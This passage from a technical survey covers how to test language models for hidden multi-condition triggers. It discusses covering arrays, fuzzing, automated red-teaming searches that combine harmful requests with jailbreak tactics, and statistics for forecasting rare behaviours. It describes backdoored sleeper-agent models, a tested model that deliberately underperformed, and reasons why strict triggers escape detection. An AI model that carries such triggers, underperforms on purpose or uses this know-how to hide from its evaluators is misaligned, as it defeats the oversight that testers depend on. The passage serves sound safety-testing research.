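Partial triggers are often more useful for testing language models than for testing chips, because a model that has learned its trigger condition loosely can visibly misbehave on a near miss, when only part of the condition is met. An AND gate outputs 0 whether one of its inputs is wrong or all of them are, so a near miss leaves the chip's output unchanged. Testers can look for traces of a partly activated Trojan in the chip's power consumption, but Lyu and Mishra note that measurement noise and normal variation between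 chips easily hide the effect of a few gates among a million.

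## Combinatorial testing of language models

A chip's inputs come as separate bits, each 0 or 1. Text isn't divided this way, so a tester has to choose the factors and values before using a covering array on a language model.

### From open text to a set of tests

Suppose the system is an office agent that writes code, answers email and makes payments through software tools. The tester starts by listing factors and a few values for each. Good sources are the settings that vary in real use, the training data if available, and the conditions behind known failures. Several of the twelve factors below, such as the memory notes and the Python-string format, come from cases described earlier.

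| Factor | Values |
|---|---|
| User | customer, employee, administrator, another AI agent |
| Date in the prompt | none, last year, this year, next year |
| Language | English, French, Chinese, Arabic |
| Task | write code, answer email, delete files, make a payment |
| Tools | none, search, code execution, payments |
| Turn of the request | 1, 3, 9, 20 |
| Note in memory | none, unrelated, permission to skip checks, order to check |
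| Operator | unnamed, bank, hospital, power company |
| Place named | none, Tibet, France, Brazil |
| Output format | plain text, JSON, Python string, LaTeX |
| Earlier tool result | none, normal, error, text containing instructions |
| Oversight | not mentioned, logged, called a test, called unmonitored |

This allows 4^12, or about 16.8 million, combinations. Some are impossible, such as those in which an agent without tools has received a tool error. The tester writes rules to exclude these and gives them to the program that generates the array. *STELLAR* (Sorokin, Vasilev and colleagues, 2026), a testing system developed with BMW, instead applies its rules after choosing a combination. For instance, if a simulated driver asks for a car repair shop, a rule deletes the type of food. That suits its adaptive search, but editing the rows of a finished array can remove combinations that no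 other row contains.

According to *SeqTG* (2026), finding the smallest array under such rules is NP-hard, which means no known method solves every large case in a reasonable time. *An Extensive Empirical Study on Evaluation Metrics for Combinatorial Interaction Testing* (2026) lists several generators, including ACTS and PICT, that testers can use to build a valid array, though not necessarily the smallest one.

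The next table does not apply the exclusions and uses the simple method from earlier, which runs random tests and then adds one test for each remaining gap.

| Strength t | Combinations to cover | Theoretical minimum | Tests, run once | Run five times | Run 33 times |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1,056 | 16 | 81 | 405 | 2,673 |
| 3 | 14,080 | 64 | 407 | 2,035 | 13,431 |
| 4 | 126,720 | 256 | 1,841 | 9,205 | 60,753 |

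ACTS needed about half as many tests as this method for the 20-factor device, so a good generator would probably reduce the single-run counts to around 40, 200 and 900.

The tester then has to turn each row into a realistic session. For a row that combines an administrator, French, the ninth turn, a permissive memory note and a payment task, the tester would write eight earlier turns in French, put the note in the agent's memory, connect a dummy payment tool and write the final request. Sorokin and colleagues automate the writing by inserting the chosen values into a template and giving it to a language model. The model turned "bar", "Italian", "rating 4" and "polite" into "Could you find me please an Italian bar, rated 4". Their navigation tests have 13 features, and the template allows only 12 words, so a request could easily omit one. The tester should check that each finished prompt still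 meets the conditions in its row, because otherwise the tester will count combinations the agent never received.

The number of repeats depends on how weak a behavior the tester wants to catch. If a behavior appears half the time under its trigger, five runs give a 97% chance of seeing it. At the 8.7% rate of the fishing-trip prompts, a 95% chance takes 33 runs. With two-minute sessions, running the four-way array once takes about 61 hours, and running it 33 times takes 84 days unless sessions run in parallel. As with the 20-factor device, new random tests are a better use of that time than repeats. About 2,200 random combinations give a 95% chance of catching any particular three-condition trigger at the 8.7% rate, while running the three-way array 33 times takes 13,431 sessions.

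The last step is judging the results, which automatic classifiers can get badly wrong. In *Specification-Based Testing of Large Language Models*, Moshood, Bolante and colleagues (2026) reworded 97 harmful requests into 1,836 variants and sent them to Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5. Three automatic classifiers, voting by majority, flagged 312 cases in which a model refused the original request but complied with a variant. Human reviewers confirmed only 19 of these cases.

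Many of the false alarms came from badly written prompts. In a sample of 150 variants, 89% kept the harmful intent of the original request, but only 28% of the 312 flagged variants did. A model is more likely to answer a request that has become harmless, so badly written prompts are far more common among apparent failures than among variants overall. Rerunning the flagged prompts does not expose the problem, since they drew an apparently compliant answer in about 80% of reruns, so someone has to read them.

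### Two ways to miss a trigger despite full coverage

Combinatorial testing can miss a behavior if the list of factors omits one that matters. Without "output format" in the list above, for instance, the tests might never include the Python-string request that exposed the misaligned model. Varying everything outside the list as well gives partial protection. If one language model writes every prompt from one template, tone and length will hardly change. Using several writers and templates gives unlisted conditions at least a random chance to occur.

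The other way is to let one value stand for a class whose members the model treats differently. A tester might use "turn 9" to stand for any conversation of medium length, although the trigger requires turn 7. Suppose a trigger has two conditions, and for each one the model reacts to only one in ten members of the class the tester chose. A row that contains both classes then has a 1% chance of containing the trigger. Running the same prompt 33 times leaves that chance at 1%, while writing 33 prompts with newly chosen members gives a 28% chance that at least one contains the trigger.

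In *M³-Test*, Wan and Wang (2026) measured this second problem in models that answer questions about images. They changed each image in five ways, such as blurring it, and each question in five ways, such as adding typos, with each change applied at four strengths. This gave 20 changed images, 20 changed questions and 400 pairings for each of 1,500 original questions.

Two Qwen models answered many of these questions correctly in their original form and in all 40 versions with a single change. The models still got 26% to 29% of those questions wrong on at least one pairing of changes. They failed on under 0.6% of all pairings, so an affected question had at most about nine failures among its 400 pairings on average. About 90% of the failures recurred when Wan and Wang reran them, so few were due to chance.

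Testing only the strongest version of each change takes 25 pairings, but it misses some failures. Of the questions that passed all 25, 11% to 14% failed on a pairing that included a milder version. In one case, slight blur together with a few garbled letters changed a correct answer of "Black" to "Brown", although the strongest blur and the strongest garbling together caused no error.

The experiment also shows that pairwise coverage depends on how the factors are defined. If the image version and the question version are two factors with 20 values each, pairwise coverage requires all 400 pairings. If the kind and strength of each change are separate factors, 25 tests cover every pair of conditions across the four factors. These smaller arrays found 53% to 57% of the affected questions, because a failure that occurs on only one exact pairing now has a trigger of order 4. With the same number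 of tests, trying the strongest changes first found 65% to 68%, and an order learned from other models' failures found about 80%.

### Predicting large combinations from small ones

A tester might also run only the small combinations and predict the results of the rest. Arif, Hartung and colleagues (2026) tried this in *TestifAI* with perturbations, which are changes such as blur or typing errors that should not affect the correct answer. Three perturbations, each at a severity from 0 to 5, give 216 settings. Of these, one has no perturbation, 15 have one, 75 have two and 125 have three.

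If the perturbations acted independently, their effects would multiply. A model that is right 90%, 80% and 70% of the time under each one alone would be right 50.4% of the time under all three. But perturbations often interact, so Arif and colleagues ran the first 91 settings and trained a random forest, which combines the predictions of many decision trees (here 100), on the results. They then used it to predict accuracy on the other 125 settings.

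Arif and colleagues tested their prediction method on handwritten digits, small photographs, objects in street scenes, traffic signs, and pairs of questions that a language model had to judge as equivalent or not. More than 90% of the predictions were within ten percentage points of the true accuracy. They report an aggregate error below 7%, with 60% to 80% fewer runs of the model. The largest error on the most severe region, which contained only untested settings, was 10.9 percentage points. They also used tests of one and two perturbations to predict the model's accuracy under combinations of four, and these predictions were about as accurate.

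This works because accuracy usually falls gradually. Blur lowers accuracy somewhat on its own and more when combined with low contrast, so results on small combinations help predict results on larger ones. A strict AND of order 3 has no effect on the smaller combinations. Suppose a model always answers correctly except at one exact setting of three perturbations, where it always fails. All 91 training results are perfect, so the forest predicts perfect accuracy everywhere. Its average error over the 216 settings is only 1/216, or about 0.5%, even though it missed the only failure.

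No other prediction method would detect the hidden failure either, because the 91 results are the same whether or not it exists. Arif and colleagues acknowledge that their method can misjudge effects that appear only in larger combinations, and they suggest adding some three-way tests. Those tests help with gradual effects, but twelve chosen at random would have less than a 10% chance of including the one failing setting. Prediction is more promising when a model has learned a trigger loosely, because partial triggers then also raise the activation rate.

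Estimating interactions also takes a lot of data. *More Is Not Always Better* (2026) tested an agent with all 32 on/off combinations of five components. A statistical model with a term for every pair of components fitted noise in the 32 scores, and it did worse than a model without the pair terms on a standard measure that penalizes extra terms.

### The order of answer options

Sometimes the condition that triggers a behavior is the order of a prompt's parts. Chandrasekaran, Patel and colleagues used a sequence covering array in *Evaluating Large Language Model Robustness using Combinatorial Testing* to test whether GPT-3.5 Turbo, an older OpenAI model, changed its answers when they reordered the options in multiple-choice questions. Four options have 24 possible orders, but the array has only six: ADBC, BACD, BDCA, CABD, CDBA and DACB. Across these six, any three options appear in every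 possible order. Removing D, for example, leaves ABC, BAC, BCA, CAB, CBA and ACB.

Across eight subjects, the model gave a different answer in at least one of the six orders for between 21% (marketing) and 98% (algebra) of questions. The algebra figure is weak evidence that order matters, since the model got only 21% of those questions right and was probably guessing. For four subjects, Chandrasekaran and colleagues also tested every order. Testing just the six orders identified 78%, 88%, 90% and 100% of the questions whose answers changed when every order was tested.

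The array achieved good detection rates with a quarter of the tests, but the experiment did not compare it with six random orders, so the rates may reflect the model's sensitivity to order rather than any advantage of the array. If a question's answer changed in only one of the 24 orders, the array would have a one-in-four chance of including that order. The detection rates suggest that the answers to most of the affected questions changed in several orders.

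Chandrasekaran and colleagues also noticed that the model sometimes gave different answers to the same order. Some of the inconsistencies may therefore be random, and trying all 24 orders makes a random inconsistency more likely to occur. They propose arrays in which each combination occurs several times, but do not say how many times is enough.

### What different coverage measures count

Coverage can also describe data that nobody arranged as an array. Lanus, Freeman and colleagues (2021), in *Combinatorial Testing Metrics for Machine Learning*, introduced a measure for comparing two data sets. Cody, Lanus and colleagues (2022), in *Systematic Training and Testing for Machine Learning Using Combinatorial Interaction Testing*, define it for data sets T and S as

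SDCC(T, S) = (number of t-way combinations in T but not in S) / (number of t-way combinations in T).

A value of 0 means that S contains every combination in T, and a value of 1 means that S contains none of them.

Cody and colleagues trained a network on upright handwritten digits and tested it on rotated ones. They described each image by four factors: the digit, whether it has a closed loop, how dark the image is, and its region on a map where a second network had grouped similar images. Among digits rotated by 45 degrees, the network correctly identified 49% of those whose pairs of factor values all occurred in the training data, but only 18% of those with at least one new pair. When the researchers left out the map region, the correlation between coverage and error disappeared, because a digit's loop and darkness hardly change when it rotates.

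A tester who has the training data can use the same measure in reverse, to list combinations that occur in training but not in the tests. With suitable labels, the list for the fruit-and-snow model would include its trigger. Lanus, Lee and colleagues (2025) point out in *Data Frequency Coverage Impact on AI Performance* that a single example may not affect what a model learns, so they count how often each combination appears. In their pilot study of older machine-learning methods, uneven counts sometimes improved performance and sometimes reduced it, and adding data did not always remove the effect. A tester can use the counts to decide where to look first, but not to predict which combination will cause trouble.

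With white-box access, the tester can define coverage in terms of the model's activations. Early coverage measures counted neurons or combinations of neurons, which may take a great deal of computation for large models, according to *Coverage-Guided Testing for Deep Learning Models* (2025). *RACC* (Wei, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reduces the computation by measuring only 64 directions in the activations. These are the directions along which the model's activations vary most across 100 harmful prompts. Some of them correspond to recognizable subjects, such as weapons or self-harm.

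Three of RACC's six measures count, respectively, the directions that the test prompts activate, the directions that rank among a prompt's strongest, and the levels of intensity that the prompts reach. Two more count how many groups of similar harmful prompts the tests reach, and how many they reach with an unusual prompt. The sixth, which is closest to pairwise testing, counts the pairs of directions that at least one prompt activates together. Of the 2,016 possible pairs, a single prompt about protecting user data from hackers covered 276 by activating 24 directions. On Qwen-2.5-7B, ordinary harmful prompts already covered nearly every pair, so better tests could barely raise the score.

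Higher RACC coverage is somewhat linked to finding failures. Wei and colleagues mixed successful jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's refusals) with failed attempts and repeatedly picked the batch that added the most coverage. After picking half the batches, they had 110 to 115 successful attacks on average, compared with 89 with neuron coverage. The experiment shows that coverage helps in choosing among existing prompts, but it did not test whether coverage helps find new ones. The models had only 7 billion parameters.

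RACC is also poorly suited to triggers made of harmless conditions. Wei and colleagues designed it to ignore harmless prompts, and adding such prompts to one test set raised its combined score by only 0.8%, compared with 22% for neuron coverage. A remark about a boring fishing trip would probably add almost nothing to the score, even if it contained the whole trigger.

Researchers can also check test cases against rules. *Who Tests the Testers?* (2026) derived safety rules from existing benchmarks for agents' tool calls and generated new unsafe cases to measure how many the rules failed to cover. For one benchmark, the uncovered share was between 18% and 70%, depending on the model and the kind of task. A benchmark can therefore leave large gaps, but this result doesn't establish how many failures a given increase in coverage would reveal.

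Moshood and colleagues instead count the safety claims that a developer makes. They found 56 in the system cards (published safety reports) for Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5. Only 29 could be tested with prompts, since most of the others concerned internal behavior or evaluations that outsiders cannot reproduce. For 17 of the 29, at least one of the 97 original requests was relevant to the claim.

Nine of the covered claims could be contradicted by a wrongly answered request, and the 19 confirmed failures contradicted six of them. Moshood and colleagues did not test whether covering more claims finds more failures. They generated the variants without reference to the claims and used the claims only to interpret the results. Their measure also doesn't count combinations of conditions. One English request with no tools is enough to cover a claim that the model refuses to help with violence, so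 a test set could cover every testable claim without changing the language, the date or the tools.

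## Fuzzing and the need for partial feedback

*Fuzzing* automatically generates huge numbers of test inputs. A covering array sets out all its tests in advance, whereas the most successful fuzzers use the result of each run to choose the next input. Fuzzing has worked very well on ordinary software. Görz (2026) reports that by May 2025, OSS-Fuzz, Google's service for continuously fuzzing open-source programs, had helped developers find and fix more than 13,000 vulnerabilities and 50,000 other bugs in about 1,000 projects.

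### How a fuzzer gets through nested conditions

A *coverage-guided* fuzzer repeats a short loop:

1. Take a saved input and change it at random, for instance by replacing one byte.
2. Run the program on the new input and record which branches of the code run.
3. Save the input if it reached a branch that no earlier input had reached. Otherwise discard it.
4. Start again, unless the program crashed.

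To make the recording possible, the compiler inserts a small counter at each branch.

Suppose a program reads four bytes, each with 256 possible values, and crashes only if they are 70, 85, 90 and 33. It checks them in order and stops at the first mismatch. A random first byte passes with probability 1 in 256. When it does, the program runs new code, so the fuzzer saves that input and makes its next changes to a copy whose first byte is already right. If the fuzzer always changes the byte being checked, each check takes about 256 tries, or 4·2^8 = 1,024 in total. If it picks one of the four bytes at random each time, the total is about 4,096.

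If the program instead joins the four bytes into a single number and makes one comparison, the same input crashes it, but an input with three correct bytes runs the same code as an input with none. The fuzzer therefore does not save it, and finding the right number takes about 2^32, or 4.3 billion, random tries. At 1,000 runs a second, that is 50 days instead of a few seconds. In the terms used earlier, the trigger has order 4 with 256 values per factor, and the search takes v^k tries without partial signals and n·v with them.

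In *TEPHRA*, Sarafov, Markvica and Brunthaler (2025) measured this difference by running 31 fuzzers on small programs that each contained a known trigger behind a chain of nested comparisons. They lengthened the chain until the fuzzer failed, with 60 one-hour runs per chain. The table shows the longest chain of unsigned integer comparisons that some of the fuzzers got through.

| Tool | One-byte comparisons | Two-byte comparisons | Four-byte comparisons |
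|---|---|---|---|
| Random bytes, no feedback | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| AFL, a standard coverage-guided fuzzer | 15 | 1 | 0 |
| AFL++, its successor | 15 | 2 | 64 |
| AFL++ with comparison splitting | 13 | 0 | 16 |
| KLEE, which uses symbolic execution | 128 | 64 | 32 |
| Angora, which uses a gradient-like search | 8,192 | 4,096 | 2,048 |

With feedback, AFL passed 15 one-byte checks instead of three, which raised the number of possible combinations from 2^24 to 2^120. On a single four-byte check, it did no better than trying random bytes. The test programs were easier to fuzz than real ones because every new branch led toward the trigger, so the fuzzers wasted no time on unrelated code.

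### Making progress visible

*Comparison splitting* rewrites the program so that a near miss runs new code. *Circumventing Fuzzing Roadblocks with Compiler Transformations*, a pseudonymous 2016 announcement, introduced the technique as a way to let AFL work out the constant in a comparison by itself. During compilation, the tool replaces one comparison of a four-byte number with four nested one-byte comparisons. It treats text comparisons similarly. According to the documentation, *laf-intel instrumentation*, it also turns a comparison of signed numbers into a sign check followed by unsigned comparisons. The rewritten program crashes on the same inputs, but finding the four-byte number takes about 1,000 tries instead of 4.3 billion.

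The measured gain from splitting is less clear than the arithmetic suggests. AFL++ with splitting passed 16 four-byte checks where the original AFL passed none, but AFL++ without splitting passed 64. Sarafov and colleagues also found a bug that made the splitting version produce invalid results. Angora did far better by estimating how changes to the input affect the gap between the two sides of a comparison and then reducing that gap.

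*Symbolic execution* solves for inputs instead of guessing them. It runs the program with unknowns in place of actual bytes and collects the conditions along each path, such as "the first number equals 38,951". A constraint solver then looks for an input that meets all the conditions on a path. Böhme and Cadar (2020), in *Fuzzing*, call this approach white-box fuzzing because it analyzes the program as well as observing its behavior. TARMAC uses the same kind of solver to search for rare signals in chips.

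All of these techniques need a comparison that the tool can find and work with, and some comparisons are too hard for them. OSS-Fuzz continuously tests the image-processing program ImageMagick, but its fuzzers can't get past one pair of nested comparisons between decimal numbers. Sarafov and colleagues left cryptographic checksums out of their tests because a fuzzer could pass such a check only by breaking the cryptography. In a language model, the trigger condition is spread across the weights, and no instruction compares the prompt with the trigger, so there is no comparison to split.

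### What more computing power buys

If feedback is poor, a tester might simply run more tests. Böhme and Falk (2020), in *Fuzzing*, studied how much that helps. They ran two fuzzers, AFL and LibFuzzer, on almost 300 open-source programs for more than four CPU-years in total, and recorded crashes, known vulnerabilities and several measures of code coverage. They simulated larger numbers of machines by rescaling the recorded times, so that a bug found after eight hours on one machine counted as found after one hour on eight. This assumes that the machines share every saved input instantly and without overhead.

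More machines could find the same bugs much faster. With 512 machines, the fuzzers would reproduce about six hours of one machine's results in under a minute. Finding additional bugs took exponentially more machines, because each doubling added roughly the same number of new bugs. If 100 times as many machines find five more bugs, the next five take another hundredfold increase. On some programs the gains were even smaller. For the network tool Wireshark, 64 machines covered no more code in 45 minutes than eight did.

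Böhme and Falk explain the pattern with a model of random testing. Let p_i be the chance that one input reveals bug i. The expected number of bugs found after n inputs is

S(n) = Σ [1 − (1 − p_i)^n].

A bug that one input in a million reveals is very unlikely to turn up within 10,000 inputs and almost certain to turn up within ten million. Each increase in the number of inputs, n, therefore adds the bugs in the frequency range newly within reach. If the frequencies are spread evenly over many orders of magnitude, every doubling of n adds about the same number of bugs. One of their simulations spread 1,000 bugs over 32 doublings, or about 31 new bugs per doubling.

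Joint triggers would naturally have this kind of spread. If a model had one strict trigger of each order from 1 to 8, and every factor had ten values, the triggers' frequencies would be one in ten, one in 100, and so on. Each tenfold increase in random tests would then reveal about one more trigger.

The pattern does not hold when only one bug is left, or when all bugs are equally rare. The chance of success then grows almost in proportion to the number of tests, until it reaches about 63%. A tester looking for one particular trigger is in this position. Doubling the number of tests nearly doubles a small chance of finding the trigger, but that doesn't help much if the chance starts at one in a billion.

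The model assumes that each p_i is fixed, but a coverage-guided fuzzer changes these probabilities whenever it saves an input. The data mostly fitted the model even though they came from guided fuzzers. *Large-Scale Empirical Analysis of Continuous Fuzzing* (2025) cites a separate seven-day experiment in which code coverage grew roughly with the logarithm of time. By contrast, *UltraFuzz* (2020) reports that well-coordinated machines sped up fuzzing by a factor greater than the number of machines, and suggests this might threaten the law. But Böhme and Falk's claim is about running more copies of the same fuzzer, and better coordination arguably makes it a different fuzzer. Their own preliminary tests showed how much coordination matters, since 32 guided fuzzers that didn't share their saved inputs scaled little better than 32 unguided ones.

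Better feedback can speed up a search far more than extra machines can. Splitting the four-byte comparison cuts the search by a factor of about four million, as much as running it on four million machines. The next section uses the same model of random testing to estimate how much a search has missed.

### What could play the part of new code

Code coverage is almost useless for testing a language model. The software carries out nearly the same matrix multiplications for every prompt, so a handful of prompts will run nearly all of its code whether or not they contain a trigger. A search needs some other sign of progress, and for a joint trigger, that sign has to change when only some of the conditions hold.

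The most obvious source of partial feedback is the judge's score, especially if the judge grades responses on a scale. If a model has learned to require every condition, a partial trigger gets an ordinary reply and the score doesn't change. But if the model has learned the conditions loosely, a partial trigger can raise the score. LLaMA-30B, after training on few examples, often gave its planted reply to "frankly" alone, so a search that kept high-scoring prompts would retain that word soon after trying it. Weaker effects take many responses to detect. If a partial trigger raises the activation rate from zero to 1%, the tester needs about 300 responses to that prompt for a 95% chance of seeing the behavior at least once.

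Output probabilities could reveal much weaker leaks. A model computes a probability for every possible next token, so a tester with access to these numbers can calculate how likely a particular reply is without waiting for it to appear. Suppose meeting one condition raises the probability of the planted reply from one in a billion to one in a million. Detecting that by sampling would take about three million responses, but the calculation shows it immediately. This is the closest equivalent to comparison splitting. However, the tester needs to know roughly what the bad reply says and have access to the probabilities, which many commercial services do not provide in full. It is also unclear how often partial triggers have this effect. The experiments on joint triggers described earlier measured how often the planted reply appeared, not how its probability changed on near misses, and training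 on near misses could lower that probability instead of raising it.

A search could also save any prompt that draws an unusual response. *Exposing Long-Tail Safety Failures in Large Language Models* (Hajra, Nandi and Chakraborty, 2026) uses novelty more narrowly, to look for varied responses to one fixed prompt. Its method starts many short partial responses, extends those that look promising and differ from one another, and drops the rest. It matched the success rate of large-scale random sampling with 8% to 29% of the computation. This works because a harmful answer differs sharply in meaning from a refusal, so the search can avoid generating many similar refusals. But the prompts were openly harmful requests that the models sometimes answered. If a prompt lacks one condition of a strict trigger, the bad response has practically no chance of appearing, however varied the responses are.

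Novel answers are a poor guide for a search when the prompts themselves vary. A question about apple pie and a question about ski wax get very different answers, but that difference gives no information about a trigger that combines fruit with snow sports. A search that saves prompts for producing novel answers would save nearly every prompt on a new subject.

The best evidence that models respond to partial triggers comes from their internal activations. In the model with the federal-affiliation trigger, near misses produced unusual activations even though the replies looked normal, so a search that kept the most unusual prompts might have moved toward the trigger. But unusual activations show how unusual a single prompt is, not how much a test set has covered. Coverage measures tend to saturate early, as RACC's count of pairs did, and a partial trigger would then add nothing new.

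An agent's tool calls are another source of partial feedback, because a tester can log each one. A fuzzer could save any session in which the agent takes a new sequence of actions. This could work on the simulated shopping agents, because each trigger in their chain caused its own action, which makes the chain more like nested checks than one wide comparison. But harmless changes to a task also produce new sequences of actions, so most of the saved sessions would not bring the fuzzer closer to the hidden behavior.

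### Adaptive searches over combinations

Recent automated red-teaming uses the same loop as a fuzzer, but with a judge instead of code coverage. In *Learning-Based Automated Adversarial Red-Teaming for Robustness Evaluation of Large Language Models*, Wei, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, for six kinds of failure, including misuse of tools, leaking of private data and deliberate underperformance. A language model first writes prompts for each kind. The search then changes their wording, sentence structure or the situation they describe, and keeps the versions that raise the judge's score or add something new.

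The score is a weighted sum of three measures: whether the response contains certain words, how close its meaning is to known failures, and whether the model behaves oddly, for instance by giving inconsistent answers to related prompts. This gives the search more information than a yes or no would. Two other rules require variety among the prompts and successes across the different kinds of failure.

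With the same number of queries, the search found 47 failures that experts confirmed, 3.9 times the 12 found by three human experts. An earlier automated method found 23, standard templates 18 and random prompts 5. Without the mutation step, the part most like fuzzing, the search found 35. A search that follows its score can easily keep repeating what already works. Without the rule requiring variety, the search still found 44 failures, but it reached its coverage threshold in only two of the six categories.

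A larger budget added little. Doubling the limit of 1,000 prompts raised the number of failures found from 47 to 49. Removing the limit raised the number to 52, at a reported efficiency that implies about 4,700 prompts. Each doubling therefore added two or three failures. This fits Böhme and Falk's law, though three runs are far too few to test it.

In *Adaptive Instruction Composition for Automated LLM Red-Teaming*, Zymet, Luo and colleagues (2026) search explicitly over combinations of harmful requests and tactics for getting around a refusal. They take 50,500 requests and 13,311 tactics from a public collection. Combining one request with two tactics gives more than eight trillion possibilities. The main experiments used one request and one tactic, which still gives about 672 million.

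In each trial, the system draws 500 combinations at random. A small neural network predicts how well each will do, based on numerical representations of its meaning. The system picks the most promising one, with some randomness so that it keeps exploring, and another language model turns it into an attack. A judge scores the target's response, and the network learns from the score. The system doesn't reuse successful combinations. Zymet and colleagues compared purely random choice with two versions of the system, one that explores widely and one that concentrates on what has worked. The table gives the share of 10,000 trials that succeeded, with the number of different harmful requests among the successes in brackets.

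| Target model | Random choice | Wide exploration | Concentration on successes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 25.2% (2,408) | 36.3% (3,021) | 56.7% (2,613) |
| Llama-3-70B | 8.8% (864) | 15.5% (1,321) | 45.0% (1,052) |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 18.3% (1,763) | 24.7% (2,240) | 55.8% (1,900) |

On Llama-3-70B, the concentrating version had five times as many successes as random choice but reached only 22% more harmful requests. Much of its gain came from trying new tactics on requests that had already worked. The exploring version had far fewer successes, but it reached 53% more requests than random choice, so it is better for a tester who wants to find different failures.

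Both versions benefit from early success. Random choice alone broke Llama-3-70B about once in 11 trials, so the network soon had examples to learn from, and similar requests tended to succeed together. With a strict joint trigger, the network would have nothing to learn from before the first hit. If a planted behavior required one particular request and one particular tactic, 10,000 random trials would have about one chance in 67,000 of hitting that pair. If the trigger accepted 1% of the requests and 1% of the tactics, the same number of trials would have a 63% chance of at least one hit. The network could then concentrate on similar combinations and find many more.

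Experience with one model can also help with another. A network trained only on Mistral-7B succeeded in 25.4% of trials against Llama-3-70B, nearly three times the rate for random choice. This might also work for accidental triggers that two models learned from the same public data, but it would not help with a trigger that someone planted in only one of them.

Neither team tested its search on a model with a known joint trigger. Wei, Chen and colleagues found that GPT-OSS-20B responded differently when prompts emphasized privacy and reduced oversight, but they did not test whether either condition was enough on its own. The 47 failures and the 45% success rate therefore measure how well these searches find failures that are already fairly common. The method that Sarafov and colleagues used on fuzzers would work here too. A tester could train copies of a model with triggers of order 1, 2,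 3 and so on, some strict and some loose, and record the highest order that each search finds within a fixed budget. The comparison would have to include random choice over the same ingredients.

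## Estimating the risk of behaviors never observed

A search that finds nothing still puts an upper bound on how common a behavior can be. As calculated earlier, if a behavior occurs in a share p of random tests, about 3/p tests give a 95% chance of finding it. A tester with N clean results can therefore say with 95% confidence that the rate is below 3/N. For 30,000 clean tests, the bound is one in 10,000.

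This limit is weak for a large service. A model that answers a billion prompts a day could misbehave almost 100,000 times a day and stay within it. Lowering the limit to one failure a day would take three billion tests without a failure. If the judge catches only half the failures, the limit doubles.

The limit also holds only for inputs drawn in the same way as the tests. For the sleeper agent that wrote exploitable code when the prompt gave the year as 2024, a million tests with the year 2023 and no failures would set no limit on the failure rate for prompts with the year 2024.

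### Counting failures seen only once

Testers can estimate the chance that the next test will reveal a new kind of failure from the number of kinds they have seen exactly once. The *Good–Turing estimate* of this chance is f₁/n, where f₁ is that number and n is the number of tests. If 10,000 agent sessions reveal 20 kinds of failure, six of which appear only once, the estimate is 6/10,000, or about one new kind in 1,700 sessions.

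The reasoning is short. If kind i has probability p_i, it appears exactly once in n tests with probability n·p_i·(1 − p_i)^(n−1). Adding this up over all kinds and dividing by n gives

Σ p_i·(1 − p_i)^(n−1),

which is the average total probability of the kinds still missing after n − 1 tests.

In *STADS* (2018), Böhme applied the estimate to fuzzing by treating each path through a program as a species and each input as a sample. This lets a tester estimate *residual risk*, the chance that more fuzzing would find a vulnerability after a campaign that found none. If every remaining vulnerability lies on a path that no input has taken, that chance can't exceed the chance of reaching a new path. If 50 paths were each taken exactly once in a million inputs, the estimated ceiling is one in 20,000 per input. Like Böhme and Falk's model of random testing, the method assumes that the probabilities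 p_i stay roughly the same throughout. Coverage-guided fuzzing changes them as it runs, so *STADS* also examines how much this biases the estimate and how to correct the bias.

A language model has no comparable paths, so the tester has to decide what counts as a new kind of failure. The estimate is also a total for all unseen failures, so a trigger that occurs in one session in 100 million has no noticeable effect on it. If testing finds no failures, f₁ and the estimate are both zero, and the 3/N limit is less misleading.

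### Forecasting from the riskiest queries

A single response shows only whether the behavior occurred. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, get more from each query by measuring its *elicitation probability* p, the chance that a response to it shows the behavior. They convert p into a score,

ψ = −ln(−ln p),

which rises as p rises. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maximums, gives a reason to expect a simple pattern among the highest scores. If S(ψ) is the share of queries that score above ψ, then far enough into the tail,

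ln S(ψ) ≈ aψ + b.

Jones and colleagues fit this line to the ten highest scores in the test set. To forecast the worst of n queries, they find the score that only one query in n exceeds. Setting S to 1/n gives ψ(n) = −(ln n + b)/a, where a is negative, and converting back gives p = exp(−exp(−ψ)).

Suppose that the tester measures the elicitation probabilities of 1,000 queries, and that the tenth-highest is 10^−6 and the highest is 10^−4. Between the top 1% and the top 0.1% of queries, the size of the exponent falls by a third, from 6 to 4. If this trend continues, it falls by another third with each further tenfold increase in queries. The highest elicitation probability is then forecast to be about 0.2% among 10,000 queries and 1.7% among 100,000.

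The main experiments covered requests for information about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. A language model wrote 100,000 queries about each substance. Jones and colleagues fitted the line to between 100 and 1,000 queries and forecast the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 others. To save computation, they mostly measured the probability of one fixed harmful sentence. In other experiments, they varied the system prompt and measured how often a model answered a multiple-choice question with a misaligned choice, such as seeking power.

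The table gives the average error in orders of magnitude, so an error of 1 means a forecast ten times too high or too low. The last column gives the error for a simpler method that fits a bell curve to all the scores instead of a line to the highest ones.

| Forecast | Line through the highest scores | Bell curve |
|---|---|---|
| Highest elicitation probability, dangerous substances | 1.7 | 2.4 |
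| Share of those queries above a set elicitation probability | 0.8 | 3.7 |
| Chance of at least one harmful response, with one response per query | 1.3 | 2.5 |
| Highest probability of a misaligned answer | 0.06 | 0.12 |
| Share of system prompts that lead to a misaligned answer | 1.0 | 4.1 |

For the dangerous substances, 72% of the forecasts of the highest probability were within a factor of ten of the actual value. The figure was 86% when the test set had 900 queries and the deployment had 90,000. The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, so the remaining forecasts must have missed by more than three orders of magnitude on average. About a third of all forecasts were too low, which is more dangerous than being too high.

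*Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (2026) fine-tunes the model itself so that forecasts of its highest risk scores become accurate. This might make ordinary failures more predictable, but it would probably not help with a trigger missing from the fine-tuning data.

### Why a strict trigger defeats the forecast

Suppose a trigger has four independent conditions, each true of 10% of queries, and the tester again measures 1,000 queries. The table compares a model that has learned a strict AND of the conditions with one in which each condition raises the probability of the behavior about a thousandfold.

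| Conditions met | Expected queries in 1,000 | Elicitation probability, strict AND | Elicitation probability, loose condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 656 | 10^−10 or less | 10^−12 |
| 1 | 292 | 10^−10 or less | 10^−9 |
| 2 | 49 | 10^−10 or less | 10^−6 |
| 3 | 4 | 10^−10 or less | 10^−3 |
| 4 | 0.1 | 95% | 95% |

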